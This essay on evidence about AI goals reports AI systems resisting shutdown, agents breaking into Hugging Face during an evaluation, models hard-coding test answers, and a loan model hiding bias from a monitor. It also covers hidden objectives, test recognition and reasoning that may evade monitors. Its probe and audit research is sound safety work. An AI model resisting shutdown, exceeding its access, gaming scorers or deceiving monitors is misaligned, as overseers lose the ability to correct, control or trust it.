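Palisade replied with a larger set of tests in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Clearer instructions did make a large difference, but some models still interfered with shutdown when the prompt explicitly told them not to, in one case up to 97% of the time. Resistance also depended on whether the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

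The change of instructions counts heavily against o3 having a strong desire for self-preservation. A system that cared more about staying on than about obeying would have had the same reason to interfere after the clarification. But the reply shows that ambiguity doesn't explain every case. The remaining cases may not involve self-preservation either, because a system determined to finish its maths problems would also resist. Testers could separate these motives by scheduling the shutdown for after the last problem, when only a system that wanted to keep running would have a reason to prevent it.

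Investigators can't rerun an uncontrolled incident with one sentence changed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing answer keys.

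The break-in by itself fits either motive. METR's investigation also covered the agents' reasoning and collaboration, including more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. Such messages can be better evidence than an agent's later account of itself, since an agent that wants help from others has some reason to tell them what it is looking for, but they are still outputs and could be misleading. METR's conclusion also leaves the underlying motive open. An agent might study a scorer because it wants a high score, because a high score would serve some longer-term aim, or because looking for the scorer had often been rewarded in training. The behavioural selection model leaves the same three possibilities open.

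### Models that recognise tests

An agent that investigates how its scorer works is treating its situation as a test. Other models have explicitly said they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, said during some evaluations that it thought someone was testing it, according to its system card, a report Anthropic published with the model in 2025.

If a model can tell tests from real use, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well in use. Its test record fits both a policy of always behaving well and a policy of behaving well only when it detects a test. More tests of the same kind will not show which policy the model follows.

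Bad behaviour in a test also becomes harder to interpret. A model that disables a shutdown script may be treating the scene as unreal and the tester as someone who wants to see what happens next. It might behave better if it treated the stakes as real. The problem is extreme for the forced-choice questions, because users hardly ever ask a model to choose between two states of the world by typing a letter.

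Some comparisons are less affected by a model recognising that it is being tested. When testers change one instruction in the shutdown experiment and the behaviour changes, they learn something about the instruction's effect, provided the new wording doesn't make the scene look more or less like a test. The CoinRun results are even less affected, since nothing suggests that an agent playing from screen images has any notion of being in an experiment.

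Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a model may get better at spotting how they differ from real use. A model may also behave in real use as though it were still in training. Redwood Research considers this plausible for systems that seek reward, because they may act on the chance that someone will score what they do. Such a system could behave well for years, and its record would look the same as that of a system whose goal was to help. Developers can also study records of real use, but these may include no situation in which the two systems would act differently. Auditors with access to a model's internals can look for the difference there.

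## Evidence from inside trained models

A trained model contains billions of unlabelled numbers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* sets out what researchers would have to find inside the model to say that it has a goal in the mechanistic sense. They would need to find a fairly compact part that explicitly represents the goal, and a process that works, in a broad range of environments, towards whatever that part represents.

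Suppose an engineer finds a state in the corridor robot that is active whenever the robot heads for its charger. To call this state the robot's goal, she has to show that it represents the charger, that it helps steer the wheels, and that it still does both when the charger is somewhere else. A state could easily pass only part of this test. For example, a record of the charger's position may have no influence on the wheels, and a circuit that turns the wheels left at every fork doesn't represent the charger. A state that takes the robot to the charger in one building may only encode a route through that building.

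The same post conjectures that a system that reliably achieves complicated goals in varied enough environments will have this kind of structure. If that is right, such behaviour is good evidence of an internal goal. But the post leaves open whether a large collection of rules of thumb could do equally well.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of these activations and predicts a property from them. Friedman and Duede give the example of a probe for truth. Researchers feed a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activations at one layer, and label them true or false. The probe gets only the activations and the labels, not the sentences.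 The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

P(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a number, and σ converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activations contain information that goes with truth.

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The corridor robot's camera images show the colour of the walls, so a probe could read the colour from them even if the colour doesn't affect the steering. A powerful probe may also compute the information itself. A large network given a list of chess moves could learn to work out the position on the board, so its success as a probe wouldn't show that the system it was reading had worked out the position.

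To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers have to change the state and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they save some activations while the model processes one input, then substitute them for the corresponding activations while it processes another. Suppose they copy a state from a run with the charger on the right into a run with the charger on the left. If the robot now turns right, the state influences its turns. A probe cannot establish this, however accurate it is, because it would work equally well on a state the robot uses and on an unused copy of that state.

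Interventions have pitfalls too. Scrambling enough of a model's activations will change almost any behaviour, so an edit should produce the change the researchers predicted and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. If an edit has no effect, the model may still use the edited state, because it may also store the same information elsewhere. An edit that sends the robot to a different room may have changed the robot's goal, or only its belief about where the charger is.

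### The key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines all these methods. The experimenters tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, on a square grid. They gave it a text map showing the walls, the open squares, its own position and a goal square, and prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing and then chose one move at a time. Since the map showed everything, the experimenters could calculate the best moves and didn't have to allow for what the model might have forgotten.

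The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It also did worse when there were more walls. Reflecting the grids, rotating them, exchanging rows with columns, or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference. This counts against explanations like the one that fitted the CoinRun agent, which went right regardless of what was there.

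Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. In grids without a door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Other grids had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one route. The model collected this key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

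An agent whose only aim was to reach the goal quickly would have no reason to detour for the key. The experimenters suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instruction in the prompt. The model left the useless key alone in 83% of the runs without a door, so keys seem better described as a distraction than as a second goal.

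### The map, the goal and the plan

The experimenters recorded activations at three layers, just before the model began reasoning and just after it finished. They then trained probes to predict what was in a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. Applying the probes to every square let them map the grid as the model apparently represented it.

A small neural network, used as a probe, identified about 70% of the squares correctly. A linear probe identified at most 39.1%, which suggests that the model doesn't store the map in a simple form. According to the poster for *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the neural network probe recognised the true goal square 87% of the time on the largest grids, but only 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal were correct. It must have marked about a dozen squares on a typical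 grid. These squares were at least in the right area, since the probe's single best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal.

The experimenters next asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded grid. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This use of internal evidence is attractive because it supplies the beliefs that an observer of behaviour would have to guess.

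However, we can't tell how impressive 57.9% is without knowing how many wrong moves would be right on a randomly blurred map. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would become right by luck. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%), although an agent's beliefs ought to predict its moves better than the facts do. The experimenters attribute this to reducing a blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they counted a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid. But this method counts more moves as right whatever the model believes.

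The experimenters also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted all ten at once, because a probe that predicted them one by one could have built a sensible plan from its own early predictions instead of recovering the model's. Using activations from before reasoning, the best version got the first move correct 41.5% of the time and the first five moves correct 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% and 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because an agent often moves in the same direction twice in a row. After reasoning, the first move became easier to recover (66.5%), but the map and the longer sequences became harder to recover. The experimenters think that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

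They also tested whether the model used any of this. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common, then patched activations from one grid into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, even at the points where the probes had read the map. The move changed only when they patched every layer at once. In 144 control runs, where the same move was best on both grids, patching never changed the move, so the edits weren't simply breaking the model.

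The experimenters infer that the information is spread across many layers. They may be right, but replacing every layer's activations for the tokens that describe the grid is very close to showing the model the other grid, and we already knew that the model responds to the grid. The probes give some evidence that the model represents where the goal is. Nobody has yet shown that this representation helps determine what the model does, and the experimenters describe this as an open challenge.

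### Moving the target in a maze

Researchers have come closer to showing this in a much simpler system. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that had learned to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner of the maze. The researchers found eleven channels, sets of activations laid out roughly like the maze, that tracked the cheese's position. By editing these channels, they could often send the mouse elsewhere without moving the cheese or retraining the network.

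This shows that the network used the channels. But Mini and colleagues could only partly control the mouse, because the network stored the target's position redundantly and seemed to have several goals whose influence depended on the situation. One was to head for the top right corner, whether or not the cheese was there.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the edit changed the mouse's goal. If the channels record where the cheese is, the mouse may still have been seeking cheese but had the wrong location for it. An edit that made the mouse seek a different object, wherever that object was, would be better evidence of a stored goal.

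Later researchers looked for plans as well as targets. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They used probes to read the network's plans for the boxes, then edited those plans to check that they influenced its moves. An internal state that represents where a box should end up resembles a desire more than a record of the box's current position does, because it represents a situation that doesn't exist yet.

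### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In these experiments, the researchers knew what goal to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a goal unknown to them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a red team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, a model with this objective will pad its answers. The red team also trained the model not to reveal the objective. Other teams, who knew nothing about the objective, then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

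*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. But the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to them failed. The result is therefore better evidence about audits in general than about reading goals from a model's activations. Developers normally have their own training data, so it is fair to let auditors use it. Such data may help much less with an objective that arises by accident, since nobody will have written training material to produce it.

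Four teams are also too few to compare methods, and people who already know the answer cannot repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The agent audited each version 16 times with each set of tools, and each audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

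The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only talk to the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. This tool had another language model write varied opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than in the usual conversation format. Tools that read or edited activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best behavioural tools. Steering the model's activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

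Internal tools were useful in particular cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With conversation alone, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 audits of one version. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. These features pointed to AI policy, so the agent asked about that and noticed the bias in the answers. The internal evidence told the agent where to look, and the model's behaviour confirmed the guess. (Two of the behavioural tools led to success in 15 of 16 audits of the same version.)

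Internal tools sometimes failed to help because the agent made poor use of their output. One model wrote expected test answers directly into its code, and the tool found features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A better auditor might have learned more from the same evidence. Some models, however, were hard to audit with any tool. The average success rate was only 22.2% for versions that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

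It is also hard to be sure what these models were hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every version showed its behaviour more than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models, requiring each to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than a model without the special training. Only seven passed. Both checks were behavioural, so the tests of the internal tools also relied on behavioural evidence of what the models were hiding.

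The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool finds it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) applied the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, to 19 small models with planted quirks. The lens revealed the quirk more readily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool may therefore fail on a test model because the training damaged the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours will also help with behaviours that arise naturally.

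Many of the planted behaviours are habits rather than goals. An auditor who discovers that a model always flatters people has learned part of how it tends to behave, but not whether it flatters them to achieve something.

### Belief, acceptance and intention

Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers can identify mental states from a model's internals without testing its behaviour in many settings. They think probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from mere acceptance, such as a barrister's acceptance that her client is innocent while she plans the defence. If a model had states of both kinds, a probe trained on true and false sentences might respond to either. States of either kind could occur across many topics, be reasonably consistent with one another and influence what the model writes. Varying the evidence and the stakes would separate the two kinds, but the probe's training sentences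 vary neither.

A probe may also track something other than truth. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that an early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". Later probes generalised better, but a probe could still succeed by tracking a property such as "widely believed by experts", which would apply to nearly the same sentences as "true".

Similar doubts arise about intentions. Friedman and Duede discuss work by the philosopher Iwan Williams, who considers two kinds of internal state that might serve as intentions. Function vectors represent a task the model has picked up from examples in its prompt, while output features make particular words more likely. Williams argues that both can represent abstract things and guide what the model does several words later, as when it selects a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it.

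Intending to do something involves being committed to it, so someone who has decided to take the train normally stops considering the coach. Friedman and Duede discuss a model that had selected "hat" to end a line of verse, but the alternative "cat" still influenced the words before the ending. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions at all, they are of a different kind from ours.

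Friedman and Duede reply that people often have a backup plan. A traveller who firmly intends to take the train may still choose a hotel near the coach station in case of a strike. Likewise, the influence of "cat" could be part of a sensible plan to end the line with "hat".

This shows that the influence of an alternative doesn't rule out commitment, but it doesn't show that the model is committed. Researchers could test whether "cat" is a fallback by varying the prompt to make "hat" more or less likely to work and measuring the internal state each time. If "cat" is a fallback, its influence should grow when "hat" looks risky and fade when "hat" is sure to work. Researchers could study belief and acceptance in the same way, by running a probe on prompts with different stakes. Friedman and Duede's argument is therefore strongest against probes trained and tested in a narrow range of settings.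 They accept that work on internals is worth pursuing, but they want behavioural studies to guide it.

### Checking a deception detector

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a more practical obstacle. The paper is about strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To test a probe meant to detect this, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But whether an example is deceptive depends on what the system believes and what it is trying to achieve, and researchers often don't know either.

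In an experiment the paper discusses, a language model wrote summaries of loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. A detector of strategic deception should respond only in the first case, so if it doesn't respond, nobody can tell whether it has failed without knowing which case applies.

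Other examples are ambiguous because language models readily play roles. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents are still secure after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, contradicting the facts in the prompt, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as one would in a story, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. In another test, the prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, another company's model, and it was hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The researchers suspect that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about what it was, in which case its answer was honest.

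Training a known belief into the model doesn't avoid the difficulty, because researchers would have to check that the training had worked, using the same methods they would need for any other model.

The problem is serious, but it resembles one scientists have solved elsewhere. The makers of early thermometers had no accurate thermometer to check theirs against. They began with cases such as melting ice, where they had good independent reasons to expect a constant temperature. A deception detector also needs some clear cases, but finding them doesn't require complete knowledge of a model's mind. The researchers say we don't yet have enough such cases, but they don't think the difficulties are insurmountable. They suggest studying models that take actions, since an action can contradict what a model says. They also suggest changing the circumstances to see whether a behaviour depends on what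 the other party believes.

Even with perfect labels, a detector can work only if different deceptions have something in common inside the model. Block's lookup-table machine would store its lies in the same way as its other replies, with nothing to mark them. The paper's more realistic example is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play a discovered attack, in which one piece moves out of the way of another, without any state that stands for discovered attacks. A language model might similarly deceive people in many situations without one state common to these cases that a probe could learn to recognise.

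### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers is more optimistic about what internal methods could achieve. In his programme of propositional interpretability, he aims to describe AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the charger is on the left or wanting to reach it. An ambitious version, which he calls thought logging, would keep a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes. He wants to interpret a system's behaviour as well as its mechanisms, so he could accept much of what Friedman and Duede say about the need for behavioural tests.

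The grid-world probes could supply entries for such a log about where the agent and the goal square are, and perhaps about the next few moves, but not about whether the model wants to reach the goal square. The experimenters took that from the prompt. To log a desire, researchers would need a state that distinguishes a model that is trying to reach the square from one that only represents the square's location. They could look for one by giving a model the same map with different instructions, such as to reach the goal, avoid it or describe the route, and then test any state they found by editing it.

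A log could still be useful if it left some desires indeterminate. If an engineer learns that a robot stores "charger" as its destination, and that replacing the word changes all its routes, she knows a lot about what the robot will do, even if she does not know whether it wants the charger itself or only what the charger provides.

### Written reasoning

If a model writes in its reasoning that it will mislead someone to avoid retraining, researchers can usually label what it does next as deceptive with little doubt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts this for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. But if researchers label every case without such a statement as honest, they can't tell whether a detector would catch deception that the model leaves out of its reasoning.

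The 2026 grid-world study provides some evidence that written reasoning can influence what a model does. By the time the model finished reasoning, it gave a probability of almost 1 to a single move, so the experimenters had to measure its uncertainty by running it repeatedly. The reasoning also helped explain the model's mistakes. When the experimenters hid parts of the grid, the model doubled back needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever mentioned earlier ones. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much more capable model, made similar mistakes, and its reasoning had the same gap.

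The reasoning may still omit some of what influences a move. For example, a model that takes a detour because keys distract it could write that the detour looks shorter. Friedman and Duede note that models' reports about what they are doing are often misleading.

Training can also change what a model writes about its decisions while leaving the decisions much the same. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of models that had learned the same hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The original versions had learned to answer only "yes" or "no". When the researchers asked one to explain a decision, it gave no explanation, which made its rule harder to discover. The original versions' reasoning on unrelated maths problems had also changed. They scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a judge can't tell a model's reasoning from that of the model it started as. Versions trained by a different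 method scored significantly higher. How much a model's written reasoning reveals may therefore depend on details of its training that have nothing to do with its goals.

Developers could make the problem worse by penalising reasoning that mentions bad intentions. The loan model learned to leave nationality out of its summaries but continued to act on it. Future models may also write their reasoning in a code that people can't read, or do more of it in their activations without writing it down.

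Researchers can test written reasoning as they test other internal states, by changing it. Suppose a robot controlled by a language model writes that it wants to reach the charger, and a tester changes "charger" to "post room" before the robot continues. If the robot still goes to the charger, the sentence didn't direct it there. If it goes to the post room, the sentence affected where it went, but perhaps only because the model treated it as a new instruction.
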